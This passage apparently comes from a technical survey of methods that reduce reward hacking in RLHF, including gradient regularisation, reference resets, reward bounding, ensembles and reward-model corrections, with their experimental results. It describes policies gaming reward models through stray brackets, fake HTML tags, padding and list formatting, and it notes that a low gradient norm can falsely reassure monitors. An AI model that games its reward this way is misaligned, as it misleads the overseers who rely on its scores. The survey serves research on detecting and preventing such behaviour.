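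Antislop chooses its targets by counting words, without using a reward model. A model may overuse "Elara" because a reward model scored the name highly, or because it learned the habit from its pretraining data or from demonstrations written by another model. The results therefore show that developers can remove thousands of phrases with little loss of quality, but not that doing so reduces reward hacking.

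The same count could still catch some hacks. A model that puts "galactic" in every story uses the word far more often than human authors do, so Antislop would list it without anyone having to guess it in advance. To find out whether preference training was responsible, a developer could use the reference model's writing in the ratio instead of human writing. A word that was rare before training and common afterwards is much more likely to be a hack than one the model always overused. The count would miss most flattery and invented evidence, because they don't depend on particular words.

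Suppressing one phrase can also lead a model to overuse another. Paech and colleagues' pipeline therefore generates a second set of stories with the first list of patterns banned and counts again. They can then add any new overused phrases to the list. However, FTPO doesn't change the reward model, so if the reward model caused the overuse, further training against it would reward the old phrases again.

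## Does steering training towards flat optima avoid the cost?

GAA looks for exploits one token at a time, but its developer had a broader theory that exploits sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward and good policies on broad ones. A slight change to a good policy should lower its reward only slightly, but an exploit may depend on one precise behavior, so a slight change could lose most of the reward. If the theory is right, training could avoid the narrow peaks without anyone knowing what the exploits look like, and without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

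### The landscape around a hacking policy

GAA's developer looked for such peaks by training GPT-2 small with ordinary PPO on two versions of the sentiment reward. The first was the plain sentiment score. The second added a point for each use of the bonus word, with no upper limit, and the policies trained on it ended up repeating the word constantly.

The developer then used the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, to find the direction in which the training objective curved most sharply around each policy. Measuring the objective while moving the parameters along that direction gives a cross-section of it. Close to the policy, the cross-sections of hacking and non-hacking policies looked much alike. Farther away, the objective fell much more around the hacking policies than around the others. The contrast was clearest when only the network's last layer changed. The objective then stayed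 nearly level around the non-hacking policies but dropped abruptly on one side of the hacking ones.

These plots are weak evidence at best. The hacking policies had far more reward to lose, so a large drop in reward doesn't prove that their peaks were narrow, and the developer warns against comparing heights between runs. The plots also look similar close to the policy, which counts against any method that measures only the slope there.

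### From a gentle slope to an accurate reward model

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues give the idea a theoretical basis and a practical method. Ideally, they would penalise the reward model's error on the policy's current responses. Measuring that error would take new preference labels throughout training, so they penalise the gradient norm instead. This is the steepness of the proxy reward as the policy's parameters change. Their argument has three steps:

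1. Penalising the gradient norm steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the proxy reward.
2. At a flat maximum, small changes to a response also barely alter its score. The policy therefore rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores.
3. If the true reward changes gradually, similar responses deserve similar scores, so a large gap between them must be an error. A policy that rarely produces such pairs avoids those errors.

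The third step comes with a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $b$, but a share $p$ of the policy's response pairs are similar and have proxy rewards more than $a$ apart, where $a > b$. The reward model's training loss on the policy's responses then exceeds a perfect reward model's loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)\big)^2\, p$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $b = 0.5$, people would prefer the better response at most 62% of the time. With $a = 2$, the reward model predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

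The formula works in only one direction. Sharp differences between similar responses guarantee errors, but their absence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The proof's assumptions also fit language models rather poorly. It treats responses as points in a continuous space and assumes that the policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution of fixed shape. It also requires both the proxy reward and the true reward to vary smoothly across that space. But language models choose discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. Counting changed words would place "safe" and "not safe" close together despite their opposite meanings. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a model's internal representations, where texts with similar meanings should be close together. They acknowledge that the true reward may still be discontinuous in mathematics, where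 arguably only one answer is right.

Images fit the assumptions better because pixel values can change gradually. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked the sharpness of a reward model while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 against it. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with one measure of human preference and −0.67 with another. Both measures are learned models, and quantities that change steadily during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

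### How the penalty changes an update

Let $J(\theta)$ be the policy's mean proxy reward at parameters $\theta$. Gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. An exact update would need second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate their effect from two ordinary gradients:

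1. Sample responses and compute the gradient $g = \nabla J(\theta)$.
2. Move the parameters slightly downhill, to $\theta - \varepsilon g$, and compute the gradient there, $g^-$, with the same responses.
3. Return to $\theta$ and update in the direction $g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g^- - g)$.

At the foot of a narrow peak, the slope gets steeper as the policy climbs, so $g^-$ is smaller than $g$ and the update shrinks. If the slope is 1 at the current point and 0.9 just below it, setting $\gamma = \varepsilon$ gives an update of 0.9, and $\gamma = 10\varepsilon$ reduces it to zero. Where the slope is constant, the two gradients are equal and the penalty has no effect.

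The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, narrow or broad, and so is the penalty. Just below the top, the slope is levelling off, which makes $g^-$ larger than $g$ and speeds up the climb. In this simple picture, the penalty keeps a policy from starting up a narrow peak but doesn't move a policy off once it is near the top, so it would be a poor remedy to add after hacking has begun.

In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the update reduced to $g^-$. This update is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding flat optima in supervised learning.

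The downhill move changes only the network's middle layers, not the input embeddings or output layer. In single runs at four penalty strengths, the best win rate was 58.4% with this restriction and 53.6% without it. This result is somewhat at odds with the Hessian plots, where the last layer showed the clearest difference.

Computing the second gradient made each training step only about 1% longer on eight GH200 processors. It lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

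### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reference resets also lead to flat optima, though less directly. They keep the KL penalty but reset its reference model to the current policy at fixed intervals, usually every 200 gradient steps.

The test of resets used TL;DR, which involves summarising Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries to train the proxy reward model. The gold model also compared the final policies' summaries with human-written ones.

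| Policy | GRPO with a fixed reference model | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Three of the four policies gained between 8 and 16 points. The fourth, which already had the highest win rate, gained nothing. Resets also need many more gradient steps.

In the Pythia 1B run, the proxy reward and the gradient norm both rose quickly after each reset. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses all fell. The team measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward from 32 random changes to the parameters. Ordinary gradient descent has a mild tendency to settle in flat regions, mostly late in training. On this account, each round ends where the reward model is more accurate, and the next round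 starts from there.

Resets may help partly because they weaken the KL penalty, which is a simpler explanation than flatness. In theory, five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ should have the same optimum as one round at 0.06. The two settings did reach similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering $\beta$ on a matching schedule closed only part of the gap. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to the penalty keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. Staying near that region could help whether or not it is flat.

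The loss measurements are also weaker support than they look, because the theorem concerns how much a reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect reward model. The experiments track total loss, which also falls when a policy's responses become easier to tell apart.

### Dropping the KL penalty altogether

The main experiments train Qwen2.5 policies with explicit gradient regularisation instead of the KL penalty. Results on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, are win rates against reference answers. Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are accuracy on the test set.

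| Task and policy size | Starting model | No regulariser | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
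| GSM8K, model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping for every method, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the advantage over unregularised training. But GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference pairs and judged the results, so responses that match its biases may have counted as improvements in the win rate.

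The team also repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline three times, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. The KL penalty's result ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three runs. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient regularisation.

GSM8K has known answers, so accuracy there doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. Without a regulariser, the 0.5B policy focused too much on format, yet its accuracy still rose from 3.0% to 52.1%. Most of what this reward encouraged was real improvement, and the KL penalty limited it, lowering accuracy by almost 8 percentage points. Tuning the penalty would probably reduce that loss, since Ackermann and colleagues reused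 the strength from their RLHF runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, the same penalty lowered accuracy by only half a point.

Gradient regularisation raised the smaller policy's accuracy to 56.2% but slightly worsened its adherence to the format. The regularisation strength was not tuned either, though this method did use a higher learning rate than the others.

The model judge was easier to exploit. This judge, another Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Although it was given the right answer, the unregularised policies learned to exploit it with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Gradient regularisation kept accuracy at 67.8%, about 12 points above the KL penalty but 8 below its result with the rule-based reward. With gradient regularisation, the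 0.5B policy also did as well with this judge as an unregularised policy did with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in slightly less time (84 minutes against 88).

On MATH, a set of harder problems, a 1.5B policy trained with a rule-based reward reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularised policy got slightly better at the easiest group of questions and worse at the other four, while the regularised one improved in every group. Ackermann and colleagues call this focus on easy questions reward hacking, but it may be ordinary forgetting, since the policy earns its reward on easy questions by answering them correctly.

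However, explicit gradient regularisation has not matched resets on TL;DR, the task where resets did best. With Pythia 1B, its best win rate in tests was 58.4%, below both the tuned KL penalty (62.2%) and resets (78.1%). Those tests of explicit regularisation were single runs comparing versions of the method, so a full search might have done better.

### What later methods found

Three of the same researchers moved the perturbation from the policy to the reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, SignCert-PO, considers changes only to the reward model's final layer, which turns a list of internal features $h$ into a score. The smallest change that flips the sign of response $j$'s advantage $A_j$ is then

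$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over the group of responses. Training multiplies the advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of change to guard against. A large advantage counts almost in full. A small one attached to a very unusual response can even change sign.

On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO raised the win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%, and its final gold reward was higher than the baseline's peak, so stopping the baseline early would not have matched it. On AlpacaFarm with a 3B policy, ordinary training lowered the win rate from 47.9% to 42.3%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 50.8%. But with a very weak KL penalty, the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

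The Pythia baseline looks undertrained or underregularised. Ackermann and colleagues reached 62.2% using GRPO and a KL penalty with the same task, model and gold reward model. They searched penalty strengths from 0.03 to 0.08, whereas the SignCert-PO comparison covered 0.001 to 0.01. The two projects differ in other settings, but a well-tuned KL penalty might achieve much of SignCert-PO's gain. Neither paper compares SignCert-PO with gradient regularisation.

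Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, tested whether flatness preserves variety by adding SAM to GRPO. On mathematics problems, they used a rule-based reward and no KL penalty. With a 1.5B model, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. Both differences are within the margins of error. The trade-off was clearer on programming problems, where coverage over 256 attempts rose by 4.0 points and single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.2. Applying SAM more often increased both effects. Seeking flatness therefore reduced single-attempt accuracy here, though Kim and colleagues did not study hacking.

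### Exploits on flat ground

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a flat optimum can still be wrong, in which case gradient regularisation could cause hacking and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring to anyone monitoring it. They did not see this happen, but their clearest cases of hacking involved brackets and tags that confused a small judge, and exploits of that kind are the most likely to have sharp optima.

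Padding may be different. If each extra sentence raises the proxy reward by a similar small amount, similar responses get similar scores and $g^-$ is nearly equal to $g$, so the penalty would have almost no effect on padding.

Exploits that work on every prompt may be especially hard to remove. *Wrong the Same Way* trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. Before training, these made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut the share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems made that answer less likely through shared parameters. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, with a wide margin of error. The experiment shows that training on many prompts doesn't by itself remove a general exploit, though it didn't measure flatness.

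*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives more direct evidence that bad behaviour can be the flatter solution. Models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A model can instead learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the paper found that the broadly malicious solution was more stable. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the work, the broad solution's performance held up better when the researchers perturbed the model. When they continued training a model with the narrow solution without a KL penalty, it reverted to the broad one. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, but a preference for flat optima would have favoured the worse outcome.

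Model size could matter too. An exploit is fragile partly because a small change makes the model carry it out badly, but a more capable model might recover from the same change. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies of at most 3 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether exploits stay sharp as models improve.

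## Is it better to correct the reward than to restrain the model?

The KL penalty and gradient regularisation leave the reward model's errors in place and limit how far training can exploit them. Developers can instead try to correct the scores. If exploits no longer scored well, a policy could move far from the reference model without harm.

The three-response example used earlier for the KL penalty shows how much correcting the reward could help. The exploit there has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1, and no penalty strength raises mean true reward above 0.48. Suppose a correction halves the error, so that the exploit's proxy reward is 1, the same as the useful answer's. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.5$), mean true reward then rises from −0.15 to 0.79. If the correction also wrongly lowers the useful answer's proxy reward by half a point, the mean is 0.57. This is still better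 than the best penalty alone, but the correction loses much of its advantage because it removes real signal.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this. The true reward that a policy loses by training on a wrong score grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. They also derive a way to estimate what a given score would achieve before any training. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $r$ is the score used in training, the best policy under a KL penalty gains

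$$\text{true gain} = \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

The formula uses only the reference model's responses, so a developer with a gold reward model could compare the original and corrected scores on one set of samples. The estimate would miss any exploit too rare to appear in those samples. It also describes the theoretical optimum. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained much less reward than that optimum at the same divergence.

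### Bounding the reward

Very high scores are suspect because the reward model was trained on few responses that deserve them. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO, and its win rate fell once the proxy reward passed about 6. The same happened with three methods that rescaled or clipped the reward.

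Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with $M$ reference responses to the same prompt and passes the difference in score through a sigmoid, which is the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference response. The result lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when the two responses score equally, roughly where training starts, and then levels off. Fu and colleagues argue that this also helps PPO's value function, which learns poorly when rewards are large and variable.

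After one pass through about 33,000 prompts, the PAR policy had a length-controlled win rate of 70.8% against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The next-best method reached 67.0%, and ordinary PPO fell to 0.1%. PAR also kept its win rate through a second pass, while the two closest competitors lost theirs. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, but using none was much worse.

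But PAR didn't produce a better policy than early stopping. When Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each run, ordinary PPO scored 70.5% and PAR 69.4%. PAR's benefit is that a developer can stop training late without losing much quality, which matters when nobody can measure quality often enough to find the peak.

This is expected because PAR corrects the reward very little. With one reference response, the sigmoid preserves the ranking of responses, so it shrinks an exploit's lead over a good answer but doesn't remove it. In the three-response example, using the vague answer as the reference gives scores of 0.50 for the vague answer, 0.73 for the useful answer and 0.95 for the exploit. The exploit's gain over the vague answer is now only twice the useful answer's, down from three times, which raises the best mean true reward at any $\beta$ from 0.48 to about 0.62.

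PAR gives the policy almost no incentive to improve from very good responses to excellent ones, even when the reward model's high scores are accurate. Improving from 4 to 6 points above the reference raises the PAR reward by 0.016, while improving from 0 to 2 points raises it by 0.38. *ODIN* reports a similar problem with clipping, where a tight limit on the reward kept the policy from learning and a looser one helped only after careful tuning.

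PAR may also matter less for developers who use GRPO. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO in their setting, and PAR improved the results only slightly, late in training. They attribute this to GRPO's lack of a value function. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, so the small differences between rewards near the top of the sigmoid become large again.

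### Combining several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal which high scores to distrust. Suppose $k$ models give a response the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i R_i \qquad \text{variance-penalised} = \text{mean} - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_i)$$

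The minimum and the variance-penalised score are pessimistic, meaning that they give a response less credit when the models disagree about it. With five models and $\lambda = 0.5$, they work like this:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Exploit that one model overrates | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
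| Exploit that every model overrates | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean still ranks the first exploit above the good answer, but both pessimistic scores rank the good answer higher. None of the three scores identifies an exploit that every model overrates. Pessimistic scoring can also penalise excellent answers, since an unusual answer that only one model rates highly would have the same scores as the first exploit.

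Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses, and for the noisy condition they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same labels, varying only the random seed. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by 70% to 75% when they were noisy. Neither pessimistic score led to overoptimisation, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

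With PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance substantially. A partial correction therefore allowed a much lighter restraint, which is some of the best evidence for combining correction with restraint.

This experiment favoured ensembles, however, because the flipped labels were random and several models can average out random errors. Real preference data also contain systematic biases, which every model trained on them can learn.

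Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human labels in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining ranked a different response first more than half the time, so reward models with similar test accuracy would steer a policy in very different ways.

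Eisenstein and colleagues had to make the reward models' scores comparable before combining them, because the Bradley-Terry formula allows each model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by a different constant. Without a correction, the lowest of five scores may reflect a low constant rather than a low rating of the response. They added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

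On TL;DR summaries, best-of-$n$ selection with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of comparisons against the starting policy. An ensemble of five reward models built on the same pretrained model won 87.3%, and an ensemble of five built on separately pretrained models won 90%. Averaging an ensemble's scores usually worked at least as well as pessimistic scoring, except with small reward models on this task. Pessimistic scoring therefore seems most useful when reward models are small or their labels are noisy, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues.

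The ensembles failed on exploits that all their members shared. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers came to be formatted as lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

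Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved both halves of this result. If the errors are unbiased, training on the average of more and more reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward. If the models share an error, it remains. A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out. When each model's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

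$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models cut the variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than 50%.

Computation is another obstacle, since each extra reward model has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs less of it, with several small output layers on one shared network and the minimum of their scores as the reward. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explores ways to estimate uncertainty from a single trained reward model. Sharing a network probably makes an ensemble less diverse. Sharing a pretrained model already made ensembles less effective, and sharing the whole network should make their members' errors more alike.

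A more recent alternative to using disagreement tries to make one reward model rely on fewer features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward as $\sum_i \theta_i \Phi_i$, where $\theta_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ appears in the response and $\Phi_i$ is how much that feature counts in general. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero, so a small set of features has to account for people's choices. The model also learns a probability distribution for each value instead of a single number, which captures some of the uncertainty that an ensemble would.

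Trained on 40,000 comparisons using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this reward model predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble and 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On test pairs whose worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between its scores and answer length fell from 0.49 to 0.12 without any explicit instruction to ignore length.

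The effect on policies was mixed. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO against a larger version of the reward model. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from one policy and its starting model, preferring the trained policy in 51% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%. The other policy's score on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 44.9% to 52.4%, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 72.5% to 60.7%.

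### Removing a known bias

When developers know what a reward model overrates, they can target it directly. *ODIN* does this for length by giving the reward model two output layers, or heads. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict people's choices, and three further terms in the loss separate them:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(r_Q + r_L) + \big|\text{corr}(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \text{corr}(r_L, \text{length}) + \big|w_Q \cdot w_L\big|$$

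The first added term penalizes correlation between the quality score and length. The second trains the length score to track length as closely as possible, so that it accounts for the part of people's choices that length can explain. The third keeps the two heads' weights, $w_Q$ and $w_L$, at right angles. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality score for RL.

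With a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model and about 22,000 comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 also rated policies trained on the quality score above other policies whose answers were the same length. College students preferred them to policies trained with a simple penalty per token.

Overall accuracy changed little because two larger changes partly offset each other. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when the preferred answer was the shorter one, and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when it was the longer one. Even after correction, the model chose the longer answer in more than half of the cases where the shorter one was preferred. This may be because *ODIN* measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, so the quality score can still favour the longer of two answers to the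 same prompt.

*ODIN* also did badly in the comparison by Fu and colleagues. After one pass through the data, the policy's responses were four times as long as the starting model's and its win rate was zero, though its best checkpoint had a win rate of 69.0%, about the same as the best checkpoints of other methods. The quality head had learned to ignore length on responses from the preference data, but may not do so on the much longer responses that a heavily optimised policy writes.

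DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but developers can add a length term to its loss. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this on TL;DR with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4 as the judge. At low KL divergence, the corrected model had a lower raw win rate than ordinary DPO, though it did better once the comparison accounted for length. Both versions got worse as divergence grew, and the correction may have sped up the decline, so length was clearly not the only feature that DPO had learned to exploit.

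The same experiments give a reason not to rely on restraint alone. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of DPO's implicit reward could be explained by response length. Length explained more in small models and in models with a tight KL budget. They suggest that a policy with little room to change learns mainly the simplest features. If so, a stronger KL penalty reduces total hacking but makes shallow habits such as padding a larger share of the remaining change.

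### When length is part of quality

A longer answer may include a necessary caveat or a step that a shorter one omits, and a correction that removes all credit for length removes some credit for those too. If true quality has a correlation of $\rho$ with length, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with true quality. This maximum is 0.98 at $\rho = 0.2$, so the correction loses almost nothing, but it falls to 0.80 at $\rho = 0.6$.

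The right value of $\rho$ depends on the task. For a request to summarise a post in one sentence, it may be negative. For a legal question or a proof, it is probably well above zero, and the reward models whose correction ignored this preferred short wrong solutions to wordy correct ones. A developer who trains on both kinds of prompt would do better to correct the score towards the length each kind needs than towards zero correlation overall.

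Preference data alone can't reveal that target, because people may prefer a longer answer for its content or for its length. The drop in *ODIN*'s accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred answer could therefore be lost signal, a bias correctly removed, or both. Editing the answers can separate the effects of content and length. If people still prefer an answer after someone cuts its padding but keeps its content, the content was the reason. The deletion tests by Wang and colleagues worked similarly.

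### Filtering what the reward model represents

*ODIN* requires a developer to name the bias. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to remove irrelevant features without naming them. Their reward model, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck, which limits how much the model can retain about a response before scoring it.

InfoRM first compresses each response into a short, noisy code $s$, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the response. Only this code reaches the part that calculates the score. Training maximises

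$$\log \sigma\big(r(s_{\text{pref}}) - r(s_{\text{rej}})\big) - \beta \sum_{y} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s \mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where the sum covers the preferred and the rejected response. The first term rewards correct predictions of people's choices. The second charges for every way in which the code differs from pure noise, so a feature is worth keeping only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the bottleneck and has nothing to do with the policy's KL penalty.

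InfoRM's filter removes features that don't help predict preferences, but these can differ from the features that don't matter for quality. If labelers favour long answers, length helps predict their choices, so the filter is likely to keep it. The filter might also remove a feature that is important but rare in the data, such as a warning about a drug interaction.

Miao and colleagues trained four policies on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. To compare a corrected reward directly with a restrained policy, they had GPT-4 judge answers from policies trained on InfoRM without a KL penalty against answers from policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

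| Policy | Helpfulness: InfoRM won | Helpfulness: InfoRM lost | Harmlessness: InfoRM won | Harmlessness: InfoRM lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4% | 9.9% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% | 9.1% | 37.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1% | 14.7% | 29.7% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1% | 12.1% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

Correcting the reward worked far better than restraining the model on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts the two approaches were close, and restraining the model did better with two of the four policies. A plausible explanation is that a more helpful answer often has to differ a lot from what the reference model would write, while a safe answer may need only a small change. The KL penalty would then hinder helpful answers much more than safe ones. The size of the difference also depends on how well the penalty's strength suited each policy.

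### Penalising outliers in the filtered space

InfoRM's compressed code also provides a way to detect hacking. When Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label hacked responses, those responses lay far from the reference model's in the space of codes, while ordinary responses from the trained policies stayed close. They measure the separation with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (s-\mu)}$$

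where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference model's codes. This counts distance in standard deviations, so a shift matters more in a direction where the reference model rarely varies. Suppose the code has two independent dimensions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second.

If the codes are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so a developer can calculate how unlikely each response would be under the reference model. Miao and colleagues flag responses with a probability below 1%. The flagged share, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability, should stay near 1% in a run without hacking and rise when hacking begins. In the two-dimensional example, the threshold is a distance of about 3, so only the second shift exceeds it.

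They also subtract the distance, multiplied by a coefficient, from the reward during training. Like the KL penalty, this restrains the policy, but it doesn't penalize changes in wording that leave the code unchanged. With Qwen2.5, adding it turned the narrow defeat on harmlessness prompts into a narrow win, 33.9% to 27.1%. On helpfulness prompts, the same policy beat one trained on InfoRM with an ordinary KL penalty by 51.2% to 17.0%. The best results therefore came from both correcting the reward and restraining the policy, using a restraint based on the features relevant to the reward model.

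An excellent response that the reference model would never have written is also an outlier, so it is penalized just as a hack would be. The evidence that hacks are outliers relies on GPT-4 identifying them from a list of common patterns, and any hack it missed would have been counted as an ordinary response.

### Editing the reward head

HARVE, the editing method that Liu and colleagues tested on their matched pairs of good and hacked responses, changes a finished reward model without retraining it. It relies on the fact that the last step of most reward models is linear. The score is $r = w^{\top} h$, where $h$ is the list of internal features for a response and $w$ holds the weight of each feature. The method has four steps:

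1. For each kind of hack, collect the training pairs in which the reward model scores the hacked response above the good one.
2. Subtract the good response's features from the hacked response's features and average the differences. This gives one direction for each kind of hack.
3. Find the space that these directions span, and let $P$ be the projection onto it.
4. Replace the weights with $w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

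At $\alpha = 1$, the new weights have no component in the hacking directions. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight reward models, which reverses the weights in those directions. At 2.5, features that used to raise the score lower it by 1.5 times as much.

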